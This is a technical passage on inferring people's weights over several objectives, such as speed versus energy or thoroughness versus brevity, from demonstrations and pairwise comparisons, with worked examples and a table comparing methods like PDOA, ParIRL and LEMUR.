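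They measure the result by *representativeness*, the average share of comparisons on which people agree with their group's weights, and *conciseness*, the smallest share on which any two groups disagree. Suppose three drivers have speed weights of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.9. The first two rank the policies B, A, C, and the third ranks them A, B, C. Putting the first two drivers in one group and the third in another gives a representativeness of 1 and a conciseness of one third, since the groups disagree on one of the three pairs. Splitting the first two would reduce conciseness to 0, because their groups would rank the policies identically. A single group with a weight of 0.6 would have a representativeness of about 0.89.

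The groups depend on how people rank behaviour, so drivers with different weights but the same rankings can share a policy until a new option makes their rankings differ. Policy E from the new-road example would do this for the drivers with weights of 0.55 and 0.6.

### Weights over reward models for language

The same inference applies to language models. Developers usually train a single reward model on everyone's comparisons. If they instead have separate reward models for thoroughness and brevity, they can infer a user's weights from the answers the user picks. Suppose one answer scores 3 for thoroughness and 1 for brevity, and a shorter answer scores 1 and 2. A user who puts weight $w$ on thoroughness and $1 - w$ on brevity values them at $1 + 2w$ and $2 - w$, so choosing the shorter answer suggests that $w$ is below one third. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to several such choices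 involves only one unknown per reward model.

These scores are less reliable than a reading from an energy meter. If the brevity model also gives higher scores to curt answers, a user who wants short but friendly replies will seem not to care much about brevity. This is the missing-objective problem again, and a reward model can also measure its intended objective inaccurately.

Other methods describe each user with a list of learned numbers, called an embedding, and condition the reward or the language model on it. Adikari and colleagues mention a related method, variational preference learning, which infers a hidden description of the user from a few of their comparisons. An embedding can represent tastes that nobody has named, but users cannot read or correct it the way they could a weight on brevity. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid embeddings in their work on societies and concede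 that their method therefore needs more data for each new person.

### Combining demonstrations with a few questions

When the dataset records the objectives, comparisons and demonstrations provide evidence about the same weights, so a learner can use both. In Bayes' rule, each answer adds one term to the logarithm of the posterior:

$$\log P(\mathbf{w} \mid \text{both}) = \log P(\mathbf{w} \mid \text{demonstrations}) + \sum_j \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \Delta_j}} + \text{constant}$$

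where $\Delta_j$ is the return vector of the chosen run minus that of the rejected one. The runs can come from the existing dataset, so nobody has to try anything in the environment. Lin and colleagues tested PDOA with demonstrations alone, but its loss could include these terms with little change.

A demonstration quickly narrows the range of possible weights, because one trip contains hundreds of decisions. Questions can then narrow it further. After a demonstration of B, asking whether the driver would give up 1.06 units of energy for one more unit of speed splits the remaining range in half. Three questions that each halve the range, with perfect answers, would reduce its width from 0.303 to 0.038.

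However, answers to such close questions are unreliable. For a driver with a weight of 0.6, that exchange improves utility by only 0.175, and with $\beta = 1$ the driver would accept it just 54% of the time. Multiplying both amounts by four raises this to 67%. Larger differences therefore make the answers more reliable, but the dataset may not contain runs that show them.

A question is also not worth asking if its answer would not change the policy, such as one that narrows B's range when A, B and C are the only options. Asking is rarely worthwhile when two policies are nearly tied, either. If PDOA estimates the speed weight at about 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.02, it is unclear whether A or B is better, but their utilities differ by less than half a point over the likely range of weights.

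The best reason to ask people questions is that their answers depend less on skill than their demonstrations do. The driver with a speed weight of 0.2 who never learned to drive economically gets B's returns, but would pick C about 86% of the time when shown clips of B and C. A driver with a weight of 0.5 would pick C only 18% of the time, so each choice of C favours a weight of 0.2 over 0.5 by nearly 5 to 1.

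Simply adding up the evidence would not be enough, though, because it would take about ten consistent answers just to cancel out the misleading evidence from ten trips like B. PDOA also overcounts correlated transitions, which would make the imbalance worse. A learner should therefore give demonstrations less influence when the driver's skill is in doubt, or treat a conflict between the driving and the answers as a sign that one of its assumptions is wrong.

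Questions can also reveal a missing objective. A driver who cares only about speed and energy should be equally likely to pick either of two runs with the same returns on both. If the driver with the fragile parcels picks the smoother run in all eight such comparisons, which would happen by chance once in 256 cases, the reward vector is probably incomplete. The driver can then explain what was wrong with the other runs, which more demonstrations would not do.

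| Approach | What it needs beforehand | What it infers | What people do | How it can fail | When it is the better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights from demonstrations, as in PDOA | A dataset with rewards for every objective and many trade-offs | Weights | Provide a few expert runs | It mistakes poor skill or a missing objective for a trade-off | Objectives are recorded and nobody may experiment |
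| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Recorded features and a model of the possible runs | Feature weights and the expert's reliability | Provide runs, including occasional lapses | Repeated errors look like preferences | The environment is small or well understood |
| ParIRL | An environment to practise in | Rewards and a range of policies | Provide runs by two contrasting experts | The policies stay between the two experts | Rewards are hard to measure but a simulator exists |
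| Comparisons with recorded objectives | Recorded runs with rewards | Weights | Choose the better of two runs | Close choices get unreliable answers | People can judge a trade-off but not demonstrate it |
| Pb-MORL | An environment and a teacher who can apply any weights | A reward for each objective | Give thousands of answers under stated weights | People may be unable to judge by weights that are not their own | Objectives are easy to judge but hard to measure |
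| LEMUR | An environment and access to each person during training | A reward for each person | Give hundreds of answers each | It leaves the compromise for people to choose | Several people with different aims share one agent |
| Comparisons with an "incomparable" answer | The number of objectives | A reward vector | Choose among four answers | Three or more objectives cannot be told apart | People have not settled their trade-off |
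| Value-system learning | Named values with a shared meaning | What each value means and how people weigh it | Compare runs on each value, and choose or compare runs overall | People may mean different things by the same value | Many people use the same values and want an explanation |
| Demonstrations with a few questions | The same dataset as for PDOA | Weights, and signs of a wrong assumption | Provide a few runs and answer selected questions | Overcounted demonstrations can drown out the answers | The demonstrator's skill or the list of objectives is in doubt |
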